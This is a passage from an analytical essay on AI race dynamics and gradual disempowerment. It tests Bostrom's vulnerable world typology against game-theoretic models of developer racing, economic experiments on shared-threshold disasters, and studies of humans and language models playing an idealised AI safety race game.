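AI executives' statements about a pause are some evidence of which type the race belongs to. According to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in. Anthropic wrote in June 2026, as Lawfare reported, that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*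 (2025) says Elon Musk has indicated that he takes part because he thinks the race would happen without him. These statements suggest that the race is Type-2a, because people who would go ahead anyway have no reason to want an agreement.

But executives risk little by saying such things while no agreement is on offer. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in September 2026, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race. A leading company may welcome a slowdown that keeps its rivals behind.

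People's behavior when they have something to lose is better evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. If they had simply misjudged the risk, it is not obvious why their position in the race would matter. However, neither the experiment nor the executives' statements can rule out a flaw that no developer suspects, which would still be Type-0.

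The same test creates a problem for calling delegation Type-2b. Suppose all 100 lenders decide together whether to let AI approve their loans. If they believe this will make loans cheaper and do no lasting harm, they will agree to it, perhaps sooner than they would have separately. If they then find that nobody is left who can judge a loan, they were wrong about the consequences, and coordination did not prevent that mistake. Delegation is a Type-2b vulnerability only if the lenders know enough about the harm that they would hold back if they could rely on one another to do the same.

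### Disempowerment and the devastation bar

Even if the lenders know about the harm, delegation fits only part of the definition of Type-2b. The firms that delegate are what Bostrom calls "individually insignificant", and they act from ordinary motives such as money and convenience. But the definition also requires that their combined actions cause civilizational devastation.

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes two ways people might lose influence over the economy. In "relative disempowerment", they stay wealthy because they own capital or receive government payments, but they direct a shrinking share of economic activity. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy, or because nobody maintains the supply chains they depend on.

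Suppose world GDP grows tenfold while people's share of it falls from the whole to a fifth. They would have twice as much as before, although four fifths of the economy would serve purposes that meant nothing to them. If their share fell to a twentieth, they would have half as much as before, and many of the poorest might die. Neither case would meet Bostrom's criterion of a fall in GDP of more than 50 per cent, because GDP would be ten times its old level in both. Only the second case could still meet his threshold through deaths.

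Whether firms with the same motives create a Type-2b vulnerability could therefore depend on whether the economy kept feeding people. This fits poorly with a typology meant to sort dangers by who causes them and why.

A defender could reply that Bostrom counts any destructive event "at least as bad as" the deaths or the fall in GDP. Disempowerment could then qualify if permanently losing control of its future would be worse for humanity than losing 15 per cent of its people. But a slow loss of influence is hardly an event, and people who lived comfortably through it might not think it bad enough to justify much stronger surveillance and world government.

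The existential-risk version fits relative disempowerment better, because it includes any permanent blighting of humanity's potential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise lists permanent disempowerment separately from extinction and irreversible collapse, and says that it could happen while people survived and prospered. The existential version is normally harder to satisfy, since a disaster that killed 15 per cent of people might leave the survivors able to recover, but it is the only version that clearly applies here.

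It also requires different evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may still be able to overrule the AI systems, replace them or change the institutions that use them. Counting the firms that let AI make decisions doesn't show whether those options remain. Laws and job titles may not show much either. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that people could keep their votes and formal authority after real power had moved elsewhere. For example, a lender's board might have the legal right to overrule its loan system, but the lender might employ nobody who could tell when the board should do so.

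Gradual harm could also reach the ordinary bar by ending in a sudden collapse. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" risks, where one abrupt event ruins humanity's future, with "accumulative" ones, where smaller harms such as cyberattacks, disinformation and loss of trust in institutions weaken society until a modest shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. When people delegate work to AI, the shock might be the failure of a model that most hospitals and power companies relied on.

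Kasirzadeh's distinction is the closest published parallel to Bostrom's two subtypes, but she sorts risks by how the harm comes about, while he sorts them by what each actor can do and has reason to do. Some of the harms on her list are intended, unlike those in Type-2b. Her distinction is also more useful for separating the possible results of delegation, since it would put a collapse under accumulative risk and leave comfortable disempowerment as a separate problem.

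### What the other lenses already separate

Even without Bostrom's types, economists could expect racing among a few labs to differ from delegation by many institutions, because Olson had already distinguished small groups, where each member's restraint is noticeable, from large ones, where it is not. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours one Saturday in September 2026. Endorsing a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out, but thousands of lenders, hospitals and ministries could hardly have even endorsed one in a day.

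Bostrom's subtypes also differ in how much harm one actor can do, which need not depend on the number of actors. Karpf writes of "a handful" of companies in the race, while Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a world with "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". Even if Amodei's description is more accurate, the race would not become Type-2b as long as each developer could cause a catastrophe alone. It would still meet the wording of Type-2a, although Bostrom mostly had in mind states and perhaps a few other powerful actors. If four companies each slightly weakened a defence that everyone relied on, they would do the kind of damage that Type-2b describes without being "a great many". Bostrom gives no number for that phrase, and this case fits neither subtype.

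The harm that one actor can do determines how much restraint is enough. If 99 of 100 actors hold back, they prevent nearly all the damage when each would do only a little, but their restraint may achieve nothing when the remaining actor can devastate civilization. The threshold game accounts for this through *T*, the number of actors it takes to cause the disaster, while Olson's distinction leaves it out.

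The structural perspective usually groups racing and delegation together. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* uses the single heading "AI race" for the pressure on states and companies to develop and adopt AI quickly. Grey and Segerie treat race dynamics as an amplifier that makes every AI risk worse, regardless of the technology or how it fails. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, one expert revised their ratings after concluding that competition could lead to quite severe harms through cutting corners on safety and pressure to deploy.

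This view has some merit, because a race can lead to a disaster of any type. A hurried developer might neglect security and let a terrorist steal a model, which could create a Type-1 vulnerability. It might also miss an unsuspected flaw or persuade customers to delegate before they were ready. Someone who classifies the race as Type-2a may prepare only for a disaster in which a developer knowingly takes too great a risk. *Against racing to AGI* makes a similar point about remedies. If engineers aligned every leading AI system, they would remove the danger of a takeover by misaligned AI but leave several other catastrophic risks in place.

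The table applies the three lenses to four AI cases. The last column shows what Bostrom's type adds beyond the other two lenses.

| Case | Vulnerable world type | Collective-action lens | Structural lens | Does the type change what one would do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals release superintelligent AI before they know it is safe | Type-2a, through a risk of devastation | Small group in which one holdout may be enough for disaster | Competitive pressure on developers | Hardly. All three lenses lead to the few leading developers |
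| A developer wrongly thinks its model is harmless and would release it even without rivals | Type-0 | No failure to cooperate | Mostly an ordinary accident | Yes. Better tests could help, but a pact among developers who share the mistake would not |
| Many firms hand decisions to AI until people cannot take them back | Type-2b if devastation follows, otherwise at most the existential version | Large group in which no firm's restraint is noticeable | Pressure that grows as more firms delegate | Partly. It gives a reason to look for the threshold and to ask how bad the result would be |
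| AI reveals where a nuclear power hides its submarines | Type-2a, through a deliberate attack | Small group of states that fear one another | AI undermines deterrence | No. The structural lens already identifies the pressure to strike early |

Identifying the type of risk makes the clearest difference when a developer misjudges its own model, but economists have a close equivalent of Bostrom's test. They often compare what competitors do with what a single planner would do with the same information. If the planner would also release the model, competition is not to blame. Bostrom makes this comparison an explicit step in diagnosing a technological disaster, which is easy to skip when everyone is focused on a race. A government that skips it could persuade every developer to slow down and still see them all release models with the same undetected flaw.

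## Whether competitors can restrain themselves: the formal models

Developers who know that a release is dangerous may still go ahead because they expect their rivals to. Bostrom's hypothesis implies that at some level of technology this will end in disaster unless the world has much stronger governance. Game theorists can test part of this claim because their models of an AI race usually include no government. If the players in those models sometimes hold back, the lack of a government is not enough to explain a disaster.

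### Trading safety for speed

Bostrom helped build one of the earliest models. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) describes *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety), and the team with the highest value of capability minus *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

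A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival builds a working AI, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than a rival's victory. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. The expected gain and loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*), so every team chooses that level, or complete safety if µ is at least *en*.

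If µ is 2 and enmity is at its maximum, two teams take every precaution and there is no disaster. Five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, which makes the chance of disaster 60 per cent. If the five teams felt half as much enmity, the chance would be 20 per cent.

Knowing more about capabilities makes this race more dangerous. With two teams, maximum enmity and the same µ, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 33 per cent if each team knows its own capability, and to 42 per cent if each also knows its rival's. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows its rival is close behind has to cut safety to stay in front. With a lead of 0.1, for example, it would choose a safety level of 0.1.

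The teams choose only once, so none of them can offer to be careful if the others are. Disaster is still not inevitable. It depends on how many teams there are, how much they mind losing and how much they gain by being less careful.

### Dilemma or coordination game

Later models give players the option of not racing at all. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses nuclear weapons to show what a true prisoner's dilemma might look like. Building them lowers a country's payoff by 1 but lets it take 2 from an opponent that has none. If both countries build them, each loses 1. Each country does better by building, whatever the other does. AI may be different, because it could also harm the country that builds it.

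*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) allows for that harm. In its model, two countries simultaneously choose between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can substitute for human thought on most or all economically or militarily important tasks. The country that builds it gains more than the other, but AGI is riskier if its builder accelerated.

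Some invented numbers show how the risk affects a country's choice to accelerate. Suppose building AGI first is worth 10 and building it second is worth 4. The countries have equal chances of being first if they choose the same strategy, while a country that accelerates alone is sure to be first. AGI built by the accelerated strategy lowers each country's payoff by *c*, whichever country builds it. If both choose the baseline, each can expect 7. If *c* is 2, a country that accelerates alone gets 8, so it is tempted to accelerate. If *c* is 4, it gets only 6, so neither country wants to be the first to accelerate.

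But a country whose rival accelerates gets 7 − *c* by accelerating too and 4 − *c* by holding back. Accelerating is better however large *c* is, because the country bears the same risk either way. The danger can therefore restrain a country that expects its rival to hold back, but not one that is sure its rival will accelerate. Abraham and colleagues likewise conclude that cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived costs exceed the advantage of being first, but that countries may still accelerate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding cumulative existential and systemic risks to a series of race games could create conditions for cooperation.

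In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a state may pause even if its rival races. A safe victory is worth 1 to a state, and losing control of superintelligence is worth −*C* to both states. The chance of losing control is 15 per cent if the winner raced, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and zero if the winner paused to maximize safety. A state that pauses can still win, but is less likely to.

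The formulas give two thresholds for *C* when two equally capable states are in a winner-takes-all race and there is little uncertainty about what superintelligence requires. Both states race if *C* is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses only if it expects the other to. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. A state that pauses still has an 18 per cent chance of beating an equal rival that races, so pausing lowers the chance of disaster from 15 to about 12 per cent. If the disaster is bad enough, that small difference outweighs everything else. Doubling the model's measure of uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners becomes a less reliable way to win.

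States are harder to restrain when one is ahead. Suppose *C* is 2 and one state would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice. The leader pauses, but the trailing state races because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. The trailing state would pause only if *C* were at least 3.6.

The payoffs in these models come from formulas, whereas Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue about the payoffs directly in *Against racing to AGI*. They begin with the prisoner's dilemma that they think supporters of racing have in mind. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. They lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely and leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability. They also lower the payoff for racing alone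 from 4 to 3, because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. Its rivals might steal its models, sabotage its data centres or stay close enough behind to defend themselves.

Mutual restraint is now stable, but only barely, because a country whose rival holds back gets 3 whether or not it races. If its rival races, it still does better by racing too, so even a slight doubt that the rival will hold back would favour racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that no country is certain to race, and that a country that races makes its rival more likely to do the same. They also expect cooperation to bring benefits of its own, which would raise the payoff for mutual restraint above 3. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

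### A catastrophe that cancels out

That is the situation in Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two countries are racing to deploy AGI, and the game ends when one of them does. The leader, which deploys first, pays a cost *I*. With probability π the AGI is safe and worth *V*, of which the other country, the follower, gets a share *S*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each country *D*. Their expected payoffs are:

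- Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe term is the same whether a country leads or follows, so it cancels out when the country compares the two. Leading is better whenever *V* is above *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π), which does not depend on *D*.

Suppose the winner takes everything, so *S* = 0, and let π = 0.8, *I* = 10, *V* = 30 and *D* = 100. The leader can expect to lose 6 and the follower 20. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather deploy first and lose 6 than follow and lose 20. If *D* were 1,000, the leader would expect to lose 186 and the follower 200, so each would still want to deploy first.

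Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of *V* in which countries deploy despite expecting a loss. With these figures, it runs from 12.5 to 37.5 if *D* is 100, and from 12.5 to 262.5 if *D* is 1,000. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range. In nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a more destructive war gives a country more reason to wait, because it can expect to survive if it does not strike first.

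The effect can be even worse if each country thinks it is more careful than the other. Suppose a country believes its own AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70 per cent chance. If *D* is 100, deploying first seems to prevent an expected loss of 10, which covers the cost of deployment. The country would deploy for any positive *V*, and a larger *D* would make it more eager. A country that trusted its rival's safety work more than its own would react in the opposite way, but Tan cites several AI executives who justify racing by saying they are more careful than their rivals.

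Tan also expects that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would do little to slow the race, because it would mainly raise people's estimates of *D*. But it might also lower their estimates of π, which, unlike *D*, does not cancel out. If that estimate fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the lowest *V* at which countries deploy would double to 25.

### Firms that can change speed

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about danger. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and each can see what the other has done. Safety work advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster is possible only while the more capable firm is ahead of safety work. During that time, both firms face a hazard, the yearly rate at which a disaster might permanently end their profits.

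A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. If the firms race side by side, each firm's profits grow at α − β a year. If both pace themselves to stay level with safety, their profits grow at only *g*(α − β), but they face no risk. Racing therefore adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to their growth. If the hazard is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, and is at least as large as this added growth, both firms do at least as well by pacing as by racing.

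Suppose safety work advances at half the top speed of development, so *g* is 0.5, and α − β is 0.04. Racing then adds (1 − 0.5) × 0.04 = 0.02, so pacing is at least as good as racing for both firms when the hazard is 2 per cent a year or more.

However, a firm can't get the benefits of joint pacing by slowing down alone. If its rival never slows down, the best a leading firm can do is stay level with safety until the rival catches up. It avoids the hazard until then but gives up (1 − *g*)α in growth, because its own capability rises more slowly. Its rival's progress hurts it equally either way, so β drops out. Racing by both firms therefore remains an equilibrium unless the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α. This second cutoff depends on α itself. The cutoff is 5 per cent a year if α is 0.10 and β is 0.06, but 15 per cent if α is 0.30 and β is 0.26.

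The table shows the value of each outcome as a multiple of a firm's current yearly profit, for two firms that start level with each other and with safety. It uses the lower values of α and β and a discount rate of 10 per cent.

| Hazard per year | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Chance of disaster within 20 years if both race | Which of the two is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 12.5 | 14.3 | 18 per cent | Racing |
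| 3 per cent | 12.5 | 11.1 | 45 per cent | Either |
| 6 per cent | 12.5 | 8.3 | 70 per cent | Pacing |

At 3 per cent, the firms can hold each other to a safe pace without any outside authority. Each keeps to that pace as long as the other does, and races forever if the other exceeds it. Neither wants to start a race that would leave both worse off.

The lowest hazard may be the most worrying, because at 1 per cent a year the firms race indefinitely, and the chance that disaster has struck passes one half after about 70 years. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits as harm from a disaster. Firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would start pacing at a lower hazard.

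Even firms that would like to pace may race if AI is already too far ahead of safety, because existing systems remain dangerous while the firms wait for safety to catch up. With the figures in the table and a hazard of 3 per cent, two evenly matched firms will pause if safety needs less than about 2.6 years to catch up, and race if it needs longer. At a hazard of 6 per cent, they will wait up to about 6.9 years.

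Secrecy also makes pacing harder. Companies have internal models that outsiders can't see, so a firm that speeds up can build a lead before its rival notices. If the hazard is 2.1 per cent, pacing fails when progress stays hidden for more than about five months. At 3 per cent, pacing can continue even if progress stays hidden for nearly five years. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting in outside evaluators such as METR, an organization that assesses advanced AI systems.

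### Why the models disagree

Tan, like Fudenberg and Koh, assumes that a catastrophe would hurt both players, but they disagree about what a player achieves by holding back. Tan compares the payoffs at a single, irreversible moment of deployment, as though, if one country held back, its rival would deploy at once with the same chance of success. Under that assumption, holding back does not reduce the risk.

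The result changes if holding back allows more time for safety research. Suppose the rival would deploy a year later, and the extra year of research would raise π from 0.8 to 0.9. The follower's expected loss falls from 20 to 10 when *D* is 100, and from 200 to 100 when *D* is 1,000. With *V* still at 30, a country deploys now if *D* is 100, because it would rather lose 6 than 10, but waits if *D* is 1,000, because it would rather lose 100 than 186. The size of the catastrophe no longer cancels out of the comparison, so a large enough one deters a country from deploying now. Tan assumes that safety improves with research time, but leaves the best time to deploy for future work.

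The earlier model by Armstrong and colleagues supports the same diagnosis. Their enmity parameter, *e*, measures how bad losing is relative to a disaster, so a worse disaster has the same effect as less enmity and makes every team more careful. The danger affects a team's choice because the team's own level of safety changes the risk.

Conversely, Tan's reasoning also applies in Fudenberg and Koh's model when rivals do not respond. If two firms are level and one will race whatever happens, the other cannot reduce the risk by slowing down and only loses profits. In the version with hidden progress, it is therefore an equilibrium for both firms to race, however high the hazard. This holds only for a weaker kind of equilibrium, which does not require each firm's plans to make sense after every possible move.

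*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) helps to separate irreversible decisions from hidden ones. In its model, two firms develop AI at full speed until each decides to stop for good, and each sees immediately when the other stops. As AI advances, the hazard eventually outweighs the extra profit that a firm could make by continuing alone. From that point, either firm can stop knowing that its rival will see this and stop too, so neither races on. An irreversible choice therefore need not lead to an endless race. But the irreversible step here is stopping, which a rival can copy, whereas in Tan's model it is deploying a dangerous AI, which nobody can undo.

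Competitors that eventually stop racing may still run a high risk of disaster before they do. In one of the model's illustrations, a firm whose rival never got started would stop after about 1.9 units of time, while two active rivals could continue for 3.5. Under the model's formulas, the chance of disaster before stopping is about 44 per cent for the lone firm and 78 per cent for the rivals. The parameters behind these figures are not estimates for real AI companies.

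If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. Mistrust can have the same effect. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm suspects the other is a type that never stops. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop immediately or never, and with high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring doesn't always help when trust is moderate, because it can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped instead of stopping first.

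In *Racing to the Precipice*, learning how capable their rivals are makes teams more reckless, and they can respond only by choosing how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether a rival is holding back and can respond by doing the same. Monitoring that revealed only who was ahead could therefore do harm, while monitoring that confirmed a rival's restraint could make it safe to reciprocate.

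Both sets of assumptions may apply to AI at different times. Companies now release models repeatedly and can change how fast they develop the next one, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model. If one final deployment could give its owner lasting dominance, the last stage would be closer to Tan's. Tan thinks good monitoring could calm the early stages but trigger a sprint at the end, when a country that saw its rival about to win might deploy an unsafe AGI in self-defence. If firms expected such an ending, the prospect of continued cooperation might not be enough to restrain them earlier.

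### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan's remedies make leading less attractive compared with following. The benchmark is a planner who counts both countries' losses. If *D* is 100 and the other figures stay the same, the planner deploys only when *V* is above 62.5, while competing countries deploy at 12.5.

One remedy is to make only the leader liable if its AGI causes a catastrophe. The liability has to be 200, or twice *D*, to raise the countries' threshold to 62.5. The leader then gives the catastrophe as much weight as would a planner who counted the loss to each country. Tan admits that nobody could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but points out that a smaller liability would still raise the threshold.

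The money would also be impossible to collect after an existential disaster. Tan therefore suggests that developers pay a deposit before deployment and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not disaster follows. The leader pays the liability in the formula only if its AGI goes wrong, but a developer that deployed without a certificate would be certain to lose its deposit. A much smaller sum would therefore give it the same reason to wait. In the example, a deposit of 40 would be enough, because a 20 per cent chance of losing 200 is an expected loss of 40.

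The other remedy is to share the prize. The countries' threshold matches the planner's when the follower's share is (1 − π)*D*/(*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*), which is 40 per cent in the example. If *D* were 1,000, the share would need to be about 49 per cent. At 50 per cent, coming first brings no extra reward, so a country would not hurry at any value of *V*.

A treaty could require the winner to share its gains, but Tan's model assumes that the winner will dominate everyone else. A country with that much power could break its promise, and its rivals would know this before the race ended. A promise to share is more believable if Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that the winner may not gain a decisive advantage, but in that case the pressure to race is also weaker. For example, if the follower would keep 20 per cent of the prize even without a treaty, the countries' threshold would rise from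 12.5 to about 21.

### What "default" can mean

Bostrom's hypothesis takes as its default the semi-anarchic condition, which includes weak global governance. In the models, two rivals with no government above them may race to disaster, pace each other or stop, depending on the hazard and on what they know about each other. Weak global governance therefore doesn't determine the outcome. Someone who thinks an AI race will end in disaster by default also needs to explain why the rivals can't or won't restrain each other.

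The models support the hypothesis most clearly when the hazard is low but persistent. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms then have no self-interested reason to pace, and disaster becomes very likely if they race for long enough. Preventing disaster would require someone to change the firms' payoffs. At intermediate hazards, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, so neither outcome should be called the default. Reliable information might be enough to keep the firms pacing, a much smaller change than Bostrom's idea of effective global government.

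A defender of the hypothesis could reply that these firms know the hazard, while real developers may badly underestimate it. If the true hazard were 6 per cent a year and both firms believed it was 1 per cent, they would race, with a 70 per cent chance of disaster within 20 years. Bostrom also expects some actors to have unusual motives, and in *Racing to Ruin* the mere suspicion that a rival will never stop can cause a disaster. These are good reasons to doubt that competitors will restrain themselves, but they are claims about what developers know and want, and they need their own evidence.

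The models also leave out mass delegation. Most of them have two players, each of whom can noticeably change the danger or prompt its rival to respond. One lender among thousands can do neither, so the threshold game with many actors describes delegation better.

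## Whether competitors do restrain themselves: experiments and the record

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know the hazard and care only about profit. Real people usually know less, and they may be more generous or more suspicious than a profit-seeker. Experimenters can measure how often people hold back by putting them in a small version of the same situation, with real money at stake.

### Games about a shared disaster

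In 2008, the biologist Manfred Milinski and his colleagues gave groups of six students €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, the students kept whatever money they had left. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 90 per cent in ten groups, 50 per cent in another ten and 10 per cent in the last ten. Five groups reached the target when the risk was 90 per cent, one when it was 50 per cent and none when it was 10 per cent.

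The groups with the lowest risk may have calculated that paying was not worthwhile. A student who paid a fair share kept €20. If nobody paid anything, each student could expect to keep €36 at a 10 per cent risk, but only €4 at a 90 per cent risk. At the lowest risk, paying nothing was also best for the group as a whole, so missing the target was not a failure to cooperate. Cooperation did fail in five of the groups facing a 90 per cent risk. They knew exactly how much they needed but still missed the target, most of them by a small margin.

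Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested uncertainty about the damage separately from uncertainty about the threshold. They put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If a group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. In some groups, a spinning wheel set the loss between €10 and €20 after everyone had chosen. In others, it set the threshold between 100 and 200 chips, and in the last ten groups it set both.

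Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and each pledged a number of chips. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. The table gives the average for a whole group.

| What the group did not know | Chips proposed | Chips pledged | Chips bought | Groups certain to avoid disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| The damage | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
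| The threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When the group knows the threshold and everyone else is buying 15 chips, a student who buys one fewer saves €1 and loses €15, so nobody has an incentive to free ride. This holds whether the loss turns out to be €10 or €20. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by at most one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also receives the usual €0.05, so an expensive chip returns €0.20 for €1. The ten students together get back €2, so the group would do best to buy all 200 chips, but each student does better by not buying the expensive ones.

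Uncertainty about the threshold also made the students less likely to keep their promises. When they knew the threshold, 98 per cent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but 82 per cent bought fewer when they knew the damage but not the threshold. Some students said they had made their proposals to encourage others to contribute.

In the threshold game from the section on collective action, fear of a threshold can restrain an actor only if the number of places it might lie, *W*, is smaller than *L*/*b*. Barrett and Dannenberg predicted such a dividing line and tested it in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. With the payoffs in their experiment, *W* has to be below about 16 chips. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) report the results in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.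 No group avoided disaster when the range of possible thresholds was 100, 30 or 20 chips wide. Four groups in ten did when it was 10 chips wide, and eight in ten did when they knew the threshold exactly.

Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether a warning could help groups that started out uncertain of the threshold. Their 240 participants played a ten-round game like Milinski's, with $40 each. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups learned from a warning that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132.

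The wide warning had little effect. The narrow one raised payments in the second half of the game, and seven of the ten groups that received it reached $120, compared with three in ten without a warning. With so few groups, that difference could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups with the narrow warning paid the $132 that would have made them completely safe, although it would have cost each player $22 over the whole game.

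In both experiments, people were less selfish than the theory assumes, but they still contributed too little to make their groups safe. When the threshold lay between 100 and 200, purely selfish players would have bought no chips, yet groups bought nearly 80. In the later game, selfish players with no warning would have paid about $11 between them. Real groups paid an average of $101, which gave them a 42 per cent chance of avoiding disaster instead of 5 per cent.

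Nobody knows how many firms can delegate before people lose the ability to take the work back, and there is no agreed scale for measuring that point. If lenders behave like these students, learning exactly how bad the result would be won't restrain them. Learning that it would be much worse than they thought might, because a larger *L* lets them tolerate a wider range of uncertainty about where the point lies. With the payoffs in the earlier example, however, that range is very narrow.

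The results are less discouraging for racing. A developer that expects to lose a thousand times as much in a disaster as it gains from one more reckless release has reason to hold back, even if the threshold could lie at any of the next thousand releases. Developers may not see the stakes that way, however. Two of the 20 groups that knew the threshold also failed, each because one student bought far fewer chips than promised, so even a good agreement among ten developers might fail if one of them cheats.

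### An AI race in the laboratory

Domingos and Han's *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* is closer to the subject. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes the game used in that experiment and compares its human players with language models.

Two players each run a company. In every round, they simultaneously choose a safe step, which moves the company forward by 1, or an unsafe one, which moves it forward by 1.5 and earns more money immediately. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each. The company in front at the end receives a prize of 100, which is split equally if the two are level. The winner may then lose everything it has earned. The chance of this rises in proportion to the share of its steps that were unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

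Even the highest maximum risk of a setback, 90 per cent, leaves a strong temptation to cheat a little. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays safe. A player who also plays safe earns 59. One unsafe step is enough to win the whole prize and carries only a 10 per cent chance of a setback, so it earns about 99 on average, while nine unsafe steps would earn about 12.

People chose the unsafe step 56 per cent of the time in the first five rounds. An evolutionary model of the game predicted that they would choose it 98 per cent of the time when the maximum was 60 per cent, and 2 per cent when it was 90. Domingos and Han had planned to compare those two conditions before collecting any data, and found no clear difference. In further analysis, they found that people's choices depended on how they had begun, whether they were behind and what the rival had just done. In Pham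 and colleagues' analysis, the rival's previous move best predicted a person's next one.

That last result offers some hope that developers can pace each other, since a player who answers caution with caution gives the rival a reason to be careful. The effect of falling behind works against this, because in a race somebody is nearly always behind. Both results came from exploratory analysis, which is more likely than a planned test to turn up chance patterns. The game also leaves out the externality, since a setback hurts only the winner and the loser keeps its earnings however recklessly it played. The experiment can show how people risk their own winnings under competition, but they might act differently if everyone's lives were at stake.

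Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the game against themselves. In the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe step 17 per cent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did so 33 per cent of the time, and Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano came within two percentage points of the human average, but its sequences of moves did not match people's. A clustering program found eleven common patterns of play. People used all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two.

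A simulated industry made of copies of one model would therefore be far too uniform. This matters for the Type-2a reading, in which the least careful developer may decide what happens to everyone. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. The seven models may have understood the game better, but their choices alone don't show it, because a model that makes few unsafe moves could just as easily be favouring the word "safe" as judging the risk.

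### One agent each

Language models are poor substitutes for company directors, but people do delegate to them. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested what happens when several people need the same limited resource and each sends an AI agent to get it. They compared these agents with a single coordinating agent that acted for everyone.

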